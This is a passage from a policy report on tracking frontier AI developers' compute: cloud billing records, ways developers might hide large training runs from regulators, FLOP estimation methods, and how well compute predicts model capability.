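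SpaceX's total compute has become a poor measure of how much SpaceXAI has available. The two Colossus sites held about 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026, but SpaceXAI had only about 1.1 million without Colossus 1. Starting in October, Google was due to rent 110,000 more GPUs from SpaceX. These are probably Blackwells, equivalent to about 280,000 H100e, which would leave SpaceXAI with roughly 830,000. Its actual share is lower because Anthropic has part of Colossus 2 and the startup Reflection AI also rents some capacity.

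These contracts also show how unreliable the spending method has become, because a developer's bill can rise much faster than its capacity when compute is scarce. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month, or about $4.50 per H100e-hour. An analyst who knew only the monthly payment and used OpenAI's 2025 price would have estimated about 740,000 H100e, more than two and a half times the likely amount. Anthropic is paying $1.25 billion a month for its share of the Colossus sites, and Epoch AI suspects that this includes a large premium.

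### What to count as a developer's compute

Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models through their own clouds. Whether the chips that run these services count as the developer's compute depends partly on accounting. Before 2026, OpenAI didn't pay for the chips Microsoft used to serve its models, and it recorded only its 20% share of the revenue. Anthropic pays for the chips its partners use to serve its models and records all of the revenue. Epoch AI follows the companies' accounts, so it includes these chips in Anthropic's total but not in OpenAI's.

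The published figures put Anthropic's compute at 68% of OpenAI's, but they count partner services only for Anthropic, which makes it look larger relative to OpenAI. Partner services made up about 10% of Anthropic's total, while Microsoft's service may have used up to 25% as much compute as OpenAI's own fleet. The ratio would be about 61% if analysts excluded partner services for both companies, and could be as low as 55% if they included them for both.

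Whether to count the chips of a developer's partners depends on what an official wants to know. An estimate of how widely the developer's models are running should include them, but an estimate of who could train a frontier model should not, because the developer can't necessarily move those chips to research.

OpenAI used roughly half of its 2025 compute, about 900,000 H100e, for research and training, and the rest for inference. Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on research and training that year. If it divided its chips in the same proportion as its budget, it had more than 600,000 H100e for that work. The gap between the two companies in research capacity may therefore have been narrower than the gap in total compute.

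Subletting can also lead analysts to count the same chip more than once. Microsoft rents some chips from smaller cloud companies and then rents them to its own customers. If analysts added up the capacity advertised by every company in that chain, they would count the same chips two or three times. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) avoids this by assigning each GPU only to its owner or operator, but it therefore leaves out the developers who rent.

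### The frontier developers' share of the world

The medians for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100e. The world had bought about 20 million by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that only about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. The five developers therefore had about 38% of the compute in operation if installation takes one quarter, and 51% if it takes two. Epoch AI thinks they probably had less than half. OpenAI alone had around 10% to 15%.

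The compute outside the control of the five largest American developers was several times what OpenAI used. It ran recommender systems, image and video generators, scientific models, openly available language models and the work of smaller developers. It also included the Chinese laboratories' compute, which the users dataset doesn't yet cover. Knowing what the five largest American developers have therefore doesn't rule out a large project elsewhere.

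The share of the world's compute held outside the largest AI developers may shrink. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, while the world's stock of compute tripled in 2025. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and keep growing at these relative rates. Their combined share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the world's supply of chips, so forecasts of chip production would be a much better guide to their future capacity than they are now.

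### What cloud companies already know

Analysts need memos and press reports to estimate how much compute a developer rents, but the cloud provider has that information in its billing system. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) studied what providers record in *Governing Through the Cloud*, reviewing the privacy policies of large and small cloud companies and interviewing six of them.

| Record | What it can show | Can a customer disguise it? |
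|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses | Who the customer is | Often |
| Hardware ordered and hours used | The most computation the customer could have done | Hardly at all |
| Power draw and network traffic | Whether the work looks like training or inference | Yes, but the work usually becomes less efficient |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | How much computation the customer actually did | Yes, but the work usually becomes less efficient |
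| Code and data | What the customer is building | Cloud companies generally don't collect this |

Billing records are enough to calculate the most compute a customer could have used, which is the rated speed of its chips multiplied by the time it rented them. The customer would actually have used less, and might have divided that compute among many jobs. But few customers of any cloud company rent enough hardware to train a frontier model, so a regulator could use this calculation to decide which ones to examine.

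Other records can help distinguish training from inference. A large training run keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with heavy traffic between them and little traffic to the outside internet. In one test on data from an MIT computing cluster, software identified which of ten types of AI model a job was running with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubt that this accuracy would carry over directly to commercial clouds, because the researchers who did the test had run most of the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware. Even a 5% error rate could mean reporting innocent customers to a regulator. A cloud company could instead ask its largest customers to declare what they are doing and use the software to check their answers.

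### Resellers, shell companies and split work

A cloud company's records show how much compute a customer rented more reliably than they show who used it. They identify the company that signed the contract, which may be a reseller. One customer, almost certainly Microsoft, accounted for 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. If a regulator had asked CoreWeave who used its chips that year, CoreWeave would mostly have named Microsoft, and the regulator would then have had to ask Microsoft which of those chips it had rented to someone else.

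A developer that wanted to stay hidden could rent through shell companies, each with its own bank account and documents, so matching names to identity documents wouldn't reveal the connection. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing the enhanced checks that banks use for risky clients, which trace a company to its "beneficial owner", the person or organization that ultimately controls it. These checks are slow and expensive, but only the few customers who rent at frontier scale would need them. In early 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign customers, which would not have covered domestic developers.

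A developer can hide a large training run by splitting it across several clouds, even if it gives every provider its real name. It could train a model partway on one cloud, then copy it to another and continue there. Each provider would see a job too small to report. Criminals use the same tactic on banks when they break a large deposit into small ones.

Heim and colleagues argue that a well-chosen reporting threshold makes it difficult for developers to avoid reporting by splitting a training run among cloud companies. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is just above the largest current models, a developer would have to divide the next one among more than ten cloud companies to stay below it at each. Few companies can supply that much capacity. But this protection weakens as algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed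 for a dangerous model. If such a model needed only twice the threshold, a developer could avoid reporting by using three cloud companies.

Using several clouds is also normal. OpenAI has contracts with Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon, Google and now TensorWave, so a regulator couldn't treat the practice itself as suspicious. It would have to join the companies' records, which would require:

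- A common identifier for each customer's beneficial owner, so that accounts under different names add up to one total.
- The same details from every cloud company, including the type and number of chips, the dates and the hours.
- The rate of use as well as the total. A developer that moves between clouds can keep its total low at each one, but it still needs a great many chips at once.
- Records of large data transfers, which could show a half-trained model leaving one cloud as a new job starts on another.

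Resellers would have to provide the same details, or the government could not identify developers who rent through them. Competing cloud companies may also be unwilling, or legally unable, to show each other their customer lists. Heim and colleagues therefore propose technical methods for comparing records without revealing the rest of their contents. The government would still lack records held abroad unless other governments took part, which matters because Chinese developers use foreign clouds.

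Joined records would replace much of the guesswork about OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent from companies that bill them. They would help less with Google and Meta, which own their chips and decide how to use them. Heim and colleagues warn that companies in this position have a strong incentive to misreport, and suggest direct inspections and protection for whistleblowers. Epoch AI's ranges for DeepMind and Meta's laboratory are the widest of the five, and a government could narrow them only by seeing how each parent company divides up its chips.

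## Estimating the size of training runs

Outsiders can't see a cloud provider's billing records, so they usually have to wait for a developer to release a model and then work backward to the compute behind it. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two standard methods. The first counts the operations that training requires:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and parts of words it learns from. Predicting each token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much, or another 4 FLOP per parameter. If the developer goes through the data more than once, the tokens are counted again on each pass. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token (a design called "mixture of experts"), and for those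 models the formula includes only the active parameters.

The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × rated speed × utilization × training time

Utilization is the share of their rated speed that chips achieve on useful work. In large training runs it is typically 30% to 50%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other.

### One model, both methods

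Meta published enough about Llama 2-70B, a language model from July 2023, for analysts to use both methods. The model has 70 billion parameters and learned from 2 trillion tokens, so the first method gives:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP

Meta also reported that training took 1,720,320 hours of chip time on Nvidia A100s, which have a rated speed of about 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Epoch AI assumes 40% utilization:

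1,720,320 hours × 3,600 seconds × (3.12 × 10¹⁴) × 0.40 = 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP

The first result is 9% higher than the second. They would match if utilization had been about 43.5%. An analyst who had only the hardware details and assumed utilization was between 30% and 50% would have estimated between 5.8 and 9.7 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI prefers the first method when it has the details it requires, because that method avoids guessing the utilization.

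### The ceiling set by a cluster

Developers of closed models, which they offer as a service without releasing the parameters, often publish neither the parameter count nor the number of tokens. An outsider may know only the size of a data center. Stargate Abilene, for example, had about one million H100e in November 2026. If OpenAI used the whole site for a single run of 90 days at 35% utilization, the total would be:

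10⁶ × (1.979 × 10¹⁵) × 0.35 × (7.776 × 10⁶ seconds) = 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP

This is the most computation the site could do under those assumptions. A run of 120 days would raise it to 7.2 × 10²⁷, and using 16-bit arithmetic would halve it.

The actual run could be far smaller. Epoch AI points out that a developer with one million H100e could train dozens of GPT-4-scale models at once. Developers also need chips for experiments and for customers. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, about 1.74 million H100e, had a 90-day ceiling of 9.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The largest run OpenAI announced in the following nine months used about 100,000 Blackwell chips, equivalent to 253,000 H100e, or 15% of that fleet.

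A ceiling on a company's compute is more useful for ruling out large training runs. A company with 10,000 H100e would need about 25 years to match a 90-day run on one million H100e, so a regulator looking for runs of that size can ignore the company.

### Epoch AI's database of models

The main public collection of training estimates is Epoch AI's *AI Models*, which covers more than 3,700 models going back to 1950. Epoch runs an automated search for new models every week, and its staff aim to add major ones within two weeks of release. But the database has a training compute figure for only 38% of its models, the number of chips for 23%, the training time for 15%, and the utilization for 63 models.

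Epoch AI grades each record by its least certain figure:

| Grade | True value is probably within | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | a factor of 3 | Published figures, or hardware details with only utilization missing |
| Likely | a factor of 10 | Some important details missing, such as the number format |
| Speculative | a factor of about 30 | Leaks, secondhand reports or hints about cost |

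Each grade stands for a 90% range, which can be wider than the evidence for a particular estimate suggests. Epoch AI lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and grades the estimate speculative, which gives a range of 5 × 10²⁴ to 4.5 × 10²⁷. The notes for that model give a much narrower range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. The analysts reasoned that Opus 4 must have used more compute than Anthropic's smaller models. Their main clue to the compute used for one of those models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was that it had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train.

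When even hints about cost are missing, Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute from its test scores. Its analysts fit a curve to the scores of models with known training compute, then find the amount of compute that matches the new model's scores. These estimates assume that compute predicts capability, so Epoch AI recommends leaving them out of studies that test that relationship.

Developers often don't disclose which chips they used for training, even for models that anyone can download. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. They found no public sign of the training chips for more than 40% of these models. They also note that Epoch AI has data on the training hardware for only 38% of the closed models it considers notable.

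Those figures describe a single moment, so they don't measure how fast disclosure has declined. The decline that began with GPT-4 is easier to see at the frontier, where OpenAI and Anthropic no longer disclose even which chips they used to train each model.

A count of large models can be misleading because it includes only models whose compute analysts can estimate. The first model in the database estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. If the count falls short of 30 by then, developers may have trained fewer large models than projected or disclosed less about them.

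### The closed frontier models of 2026

In September 2026, Epoch AI's summary still listed the training run for Grok 4, an xAI model from July 2025, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This estimate may have been out of date, as the summary's data center figures were. But no public tracker appears to have published a larger estimate for any closed frontier model of 2026.

One of those models is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that September. OpenAI said that training the model was its largest run ever and used more than 100,000 GPUs at the Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). 第一财经's *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Aidan Clark said the chips were for pre-training, the first phase, in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. Nvidia's Jensen Huang identified them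 as Grace Blackwell chips.

The run's length is much less certain. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives 90 to 120 days but names no source. Its cost estimate of $500 million to $1 billion doesn't confirm the duration, because it is that duration multiplied by 100,000 chips and a typical rental price.

If the duration is right, the hardware method gives a rough estimate. At 30% to 50% utilization, 100,000 Blackwells would perform 1.2 to 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, or half that in 16-bit. The low end across both formats, about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is close to the estimate for Grok 4, and the high end is about five times that estimate. A government that treated the largest published estimate as the current frontier could therefore underestimate the frontier by a factor of five.

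Small reporting errors can matter more than utilization. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* correctly refers to GPUs in its headline but to 100,000 server racks in its text. Each of those racks holds 72 chips, so an analyst who used the text would overestimate the size of the run 72-fold.

There is even less evidence about Anthropic's models. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a 2026 model it identifies as "probably Mythos 5". This figure is one writer's guess, and officials shouldn't treat it as a tracker's estimate.

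### What a single number leaves out

Even an exact FLOP figure for pre-training describes a model less well than it did in 2023, because developers now do more reinforcement learning afterward. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes successful behavior more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, which uses chips less efficiently than pre-training does. If an analyst assumed 40% utilization for a cluster that was doing reinforcement learning at 10% utilization, their compute estimate would be four times too high.

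The first formula can instead give too low an estimate if an analyst counts only the training tokens. Generating each token of an attempt takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, even if the developer never trains on that attempt. Epoch AI estimated that the compute OpenAI added to its early reasoning models through this kind of training was 1% to 30% of the compute used to train the underlying model.

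Other computation takes place outside the run. A developer may use one model to write synthetic data for another. It may also train a small model to imitate a larger one, a technique called distillation. The small model's FLOP figure then excludes the larger model's training, although that training contributed to the small model's abilities. The larger model can belong to a competitor. Anthropic has accused the Chinese company MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation.

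Developers also use a great deal of compute on experiments to decide what to train. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, who considers these experiments essential before a company commits to a long and expensive run. The final run can therefore shrink while the total effort grows. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* argues that this probably happened with those two models.

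### How OpenAI divided its research compute

The best evidence on this split comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024. According to press reports, OpenAI expected to spend $3 billion on training compute that year and $1.8 billion on inference. It also recorded $1 billion for research compute, but was spreading that cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years, which would put the research compute used in 2024 at $2 billion and total research and development (R&D) compute at $5 billion.

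Epoch AI then estimated that OpenAI spent roughly $500 million, or 9.6% of the R&D total, on the final training runs for models it released or announced between about April 2024 and March 2025. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

The two-year assumption is a guess, but it doesn't affect the result much. The final runs would make up about 8% of the total if OpenAI had spread the cost over three years, and about 12% if it hadn't spread the cost at all. The estimated cost of the most expensive model, GPT-4.5, is a larger source of error. At the high end of Epoch AI's assumptions about the number of chips, the duration and the price, GPT-4.5 alone would have cost about $1.2 billion, which is still less than a quarter of spending on R&D compute.

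Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public:

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

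About 40% of MiniMax's training total comes from one video model, whose cost Denain and Wu could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. They had expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, because those companies can learn from the leaders what works. MiniMax fits that idea but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle it.

These are shares of spending, and the final runs' share of FLOP is probably larger because experiments use chips less efficiently. If OpenAI's final runs had twice the utilization of its other R&D work, they would account for about 18% of its R&D FLOP. Most of the computation would still take place outside the runs that a tracker records. A company could double its experiments without changing its largest known run, and an agency that watched only that run would miss the increase.

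### Signs of a run in progress

A developer's remarks can reveal a run months before the model appears. On March 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a conference in Washington that the company was training a model at Abilene that he thought would be the world's best. *GPT-6*, a page that collects statements about the model, suggests he meant GPT-6. But OpenAI also trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Adds 3GW Compute Capacity in Last 90 Days Alone*, so his remark doesn't establish which model he meant.

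It does give a location, which an analyst could have combined with satellite estimates. Abilene had about 250,000 H100e in December 2025 and 510,000 in May 2026. Running at 35% utilization for 90 days, those capacities could supply at most 1.3 to 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is close to the rough estimate for Astra. If Altman did mean Astra, an analyst could have used public information to put an upper limit on the size of the run almost six months before Astra's release.

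When a developer says nothing, physical signs can help distinguish training from inference:

- Power draw. In pre-training, thousands of chips calculate together, then pause together to exchange results, so the power draw of the whole cluster can swing every few seconds. It otherwise stays high day and night. Inference demand tends to rise and fall with customers' working hours.
- Network traffic. Pre-training keeps all the chips exchanging data, while inference mostly needs traffic within small groups of chips, plus a steady flow of requests and answers to the outside.
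- Cluster layout. A large training run needs fast links between all its chips, which add cost that a company serving customers could often avoid. But many companies build such clusters and use them for both.

A utility could measure a cluster's power draw, but usually only the operator can see its internal traffic. Reinforcement learning makes both harder to interpret, because generating attempts at problems looks like inference. The main difference is that the attempts stay inside the cluster instead of going to customers.

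The test on MIT's computing cluster, which had a 5% error rate, is only indirect evidence that this would work, because it sorted jobs by type of model and didn't involve frontier training runs. No one appears to have published error rates for a test on a frontier cluster.

Even a fairly accurate classifier could produce mostly false alarms, because frontier runs are rare. Suppose a cloud company has 1,000 jobs, five of which are frontier training runs, and the classifier wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would raise about 50 false alarms and at most five correct ones. If the company first used billing records to select its 20 largest jobs, and these included all five frontier runs, the classifier would raise about one false alarm.

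### Training across several sites

Estimates that start from a single data center assume the whole run happens there. OpenAI says this was true of Astra, but it isn't always the case. Google trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, in several data centers, and OpenAI said it pre-trained GPT-4.5 the same way. Epoch AI's cost estimate for GPT-4.5 relies on the size of one cluster in Arizona, so it would be too low if other sites contributed much.

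Spreading a training run across sites is difficult because the sites have to keep their copies of the model in sync. Suppose two sites train one model with a trillion parameters, and each has to send the other a 2-byte correction for every parameter, or 2 terabytes per exchange. If they exchange corrections every 20 seconds, the link between them has to carry about 800 gigabits per second in each direction. If they exchange corrections every 2,000 seconds, 8 gigabits per second is enough. But the two copies drift apart between exchanges, which can make training less effective, so the developer may need more FLOP to reach the same result.

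Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites. Distant sites can generate attempts almost independently and need only send them to a central site and receive updated parameters from time to time. An observer who measured only the central site would miss the computation done elsewhere.

Multi-site training therefore raises the upper limit on the size of a run from the capacity of the developer's largest site to that of all its sites combined. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's capacity at Abilene was enough for about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, and its total capacity was enough for seven times as much. OpenAI could not have used all of that for one run, because it needed about half of its compute for customers and many of its chips were probably at sites without fast enough links. To narrow the range, an analyst would need to know which sites have high-capacity connections. Fiber-optic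 cables are much harder to see from above than cooling fans, so that information would have to come from permits, network companies or the developer.

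## How well compute predicts AI capability

An estimate of a training run's size is useful to a government only if it helps predict what the finished model will be able to do. The main reason to expect this is the scaling laws that researchers have found for language models. The simplest one links training compute to a model's error in predicting the next token of a text:

log(error) = a − b × log(training compute)

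The error in this formula excludes the part that no model could remove, which exists because some text is unpredictable. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the remaining error by the same percentage, so if the first increase cuts it by 10%, the next cuts what is left by another 10%. Developers use this regularity to plan large training runs from the results of small ones.

Governments care about which tasks a model can do, though, and error predicts this less reliably than compute predicts error. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes a chain in which compute correlates imperfectly with error, error with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. A gradual fall in error can also look like a sudden jump in ability, because people often count only completely correct results. If a task takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90%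 of the time will finish 12% of such tasks. At 95% per step it will finish 36%, and at 99%, 82%.

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) reports that code generation has improved predictably with compute across ten orders of magnitude, while other skills have improved erratically. It adds that many published scaling laws are based on fewer than 100 models.

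### Evidence from 809 models

The most direct test of the link between compute and scores comes from three MIT researchers. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected the training compute of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, along with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. They adjusted the scores for lucky guesses and fitted this regression:

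log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The log-odds of a score is ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), which is zero at 50%. The period effect covers methods that spread across the whole field. The developer effect, the "secret sauce" of the title, covers one company's own techniques, data and engineering. The remainder covers whatever is specific to a single model.

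Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which raises a score of 50% to about 69%. The standard error is 0.19, so the 95% range for the new score is roughly 60% to 76%. The coefficient is only 0.47 for major developers' larger models, which matter most to a government, so the same increase would raise a score of 50% to about 61%.

Mertens and colleagues report that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, but that only 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models is associated with differences in compute. These figures are compatible because they measure different things. Another 47% of the variation across all models is specific to individual models, and the remaining fifth comes from developers' own methods and shared progress.

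The higher figure comes from splitting up the scores of two top models, Meta's Llama 2-70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Between them, the best score rose from 30% to 85%, which is a gain of 2.5 in log-odds:

| Source of the gain | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| About 5,000 times as much training compute | +2.9 |
| Methods shared across the field | +0.7 |
| OpenAI's own methods compared with Meta's | +0.3 |
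| Differences peculiar to the two models | −1.3 |
| Total (after rounding) | +2.5 |

Compute is the dominant factor here because it grew 5,000-fold. When two models differ only tenfold in compute, it contributes 0.79, and traits specific to either model can easily outweigh that.

The exact percentages shouldn't be given much weight, because they depend on the starting point from which compute is counted. Compute's share was 77% for Llama 2-70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. Both figures can be reproduced from the regression by counting up from about 10¹⁸ FLOP, almost a million times less than Llama 2-70B used. Counting from 10²² FLOP would give about 52% and 81%.

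### Forecasting a single model

After allowing for release date, Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold difference in compute efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles of models from the same developer. This corresponds to a difference of 1.27 in log-odds, which is enough to raise a score from 50% to about 78% and is more than a tenfold increase in compute would add.

If an analyst knows a new model's developer, release date and exact training compute, and the regression predicts a score of 50%, the actual score would fall between about 35% and 65% in four cases out of five. If the differences between models follow a bell curve, a model with ten times the compute of another from the same developer and period would outscore it about 87% of the time. With twice the compute, it would do so only 63% of the time.

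More accurate FLOP estimates would help only a little. Epoch AI's best grade of estimate can be off by a factor of three, enough to change a predicted score from 50% to about 59%. Variation between models is a bigger source of error. An official can use compute to predict how a group of models will improve on average, but any single model could be well above or below the forecast.

### Weak points in the frontier result

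The data end in March 2025, before most of the growth in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Mertens and colleagues left out ten of these models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on how much compute the models used to produce answers. When they included these models, training compute accounted for less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor.

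MMLU-Pro is also only one exam. On a set of hard mathematics problems, compute explained 75% of the earlier top model's score and 73% of the later one's. The efficiency gap within developers was much wider, at 186-fold, perhaps because some developers trained specifically for mathematics.

The compute figures for closed models are a more serious problem. They come from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that publishes its own estimates, including one of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4.5. That estimate is probably much too high. It is eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, the largest run in Epoch's September 2026 summary, and about twice what OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2024 could have done in 90 days at 35% utilization. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth of that compute, the contribution from scale would fall from 2.9 to about 2.1, which is still the largest in the table.

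The researchers repeated the analysis without these estimates, which made DeepSeek V3 the top model, with a score of 73%. They attributed 1.5 of its total gain of about 1.8 over Llama 2-70B to compute. But their figure for V3's compute, about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, appears to count all 671 billion of its parameters instead of the 37 billion active ones. Counting only the active ones gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is four times Llama 2-70B's compute rather than 70 times. A fourfold increase would explain only about 0.5 of the 1.8 gain.

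Compute was probably the largest single cause of progress at the frontier between 2023 and early 2025, but the data don't support an estimate as precise as "80–90%".

### The best score a given amount of compute can reach

A government may care less about a typical model than about the best one a developer could build with its compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates this upper limit from about 7,000 model versions. The data run into 2026 and include newer families such as Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, whose models can reason at length. The limit is the score that only the top 2% of models would beat at a given amount of pre-training compute. At 10²⁴ FLOP, it was 83% on following instructions, 56% on MMLU-Pro, 54% on hard mathematics and 42% on graduate-level science questions.

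They then fitted the limits to models from one period and checked them against models from the next. On four of the six tests, the share of new models above the limit was within two percentage points of what they expected. In mathematics, new models kept exceeding the limit, so the same amount of compute produced more skill each year.

Zhang and colleagues also found that compute predicts this upper limit better than it predicts scores immediately after pre-training. The best scores after further training rose fairly steadily with compute, but before that training, some larger models scored below smaller ones.

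The improvement over ignoring compute was modest, however. On newer models, the compute-based limits had an average calibration error of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a single limit applied to every model. The tests covered only amounts of compute that earlier models had already used, so they can't show whether the same curves would hold for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times larger than the 10²⁴ example.

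### How fast a fixed amount of compute gains capability

Algorithmic progress steadily raises what a given amount of compute can do. To measure this over several years, researchers need a scale that outlasts any one test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests, including reasoning models such as o1, o3 and GPT-5. They gave each model a capability *C* and each test a difficulty *D* and a slope α, and chose the values that best fit the formula:

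score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Model capability and test difficulty are on the same scale, and a model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50% on that test. GPT-4 is at 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 is at 2.65. The best available models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

To separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, the researchers looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models. Models within a generation used nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute, and comparing them implies that ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units. The researchers attributed the rest of the improvement at the frontier, about 0.3 units a year, to algorithmic progress. If developers had stopped increasing training compute, progress might have continued at a little over half its actual pace.

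That estimate could be far off, because results differ widely across the three generations. Ho and colleagues estimate a gain of 0.1 to 0.5 units a year at fixed compute. Put another way, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about 6-fold a year, with a range from no fall to 50-fold.

Other methods give slower rates. Using data from 2012 to 2023, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months (90% range 2 to 22 months), or fell 2.8-fold a year. The MIT study's period effects imply a 7.5-fold fall between early 2023 and late 2024, or 3- to 4-fold a year.

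In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) question whether there is a single rate of algorithmic progress. Earlier research had implied that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues removed individual improvements from a small modern model, they could account for less than a 10-fold gain. They estimated that improvements they hadn't tested would add less than another 10-fold gain.

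Their explanation is that some methods help more at larger scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 7.9 times as efficient as its predecessor at reaching an easy error target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. They estimate that the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data account for 88% of the gains, measured on a logarithmic scale. The experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, so the figures for large models are extrapolations.

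If Gundlach and colleagues are right, developers with little compute benefit less from new methods than the usual estimates suggest. This seems to conflict with the MIT study, in which the compute that major developers needed for a modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold in about two years. But Gundlach and colleagues mainly tested changes to a model's design, while the MIT study also includes gains from better data, fine-tuning and learning from larger "teacher" models. Some of the apparent saving is compute that was spent on training the teachers instead.

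A government can use these rates to estimate how long a lead in compute lasts. At 2.8- to 6-fold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could match the leader's current model in 1.3 to 2.2 years. Huawei's campus at Horinger has about 7% as much compute as Colossus 2, which would put its users 1.5 to 2.6 years behind. Both calculations assume that everyone learns the new methods at the same time, and secrecy would lengthen the delay.

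### Compute spent on answering

Training compute also does not include the compute a model uses to answer questions, which affects its performance. A chart OpenAI published when it introduced o1, reproduced in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, shows the model's accuracy on competition mathematics rising with both training compute and the compute used to answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says a smaller model can therefore match a larger one by working longer on a problem, though it illustrates this with a schematic curve rather than a measured one.

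Research cited by Hooker and by Heim and Koessler estimates that improvements made after training can raise a model's performance as much as using 5 to 20 times as much training compute would. At the top of that range, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could perform like one trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That research predates reasoning models, so the top of the range may now be higher.

More inference compute probably still helps any particular model only up to a point. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests that a GPT-4-level model is unlikely to make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute, because getting past each plateau takes substantial research. But it includes a published example in which performance kept improving as inference compute increased 10,000-fold.

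Inference compute weakens the case for tracking training FLOP, but it gives governments another reason to track chips. If a model with 100 billion active parameters writes a million tokens to solve one hard problem, it needs 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token. One H100 could do that in about 17 minutes at 10% utilization, which would not show up in any data center survey. Solving a million such problems a day would keep about 12,000 H100s busy, which is much harder to hide. Compute data can therefore help governments identify who could run a capable model on a large scale, but they offer little protection against someone who needs the model to solve just one dangerous problem.

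### A measure of risk or a first filter

The main public dispute over compute as a proxy is about legal thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶. Hooker argues that such thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

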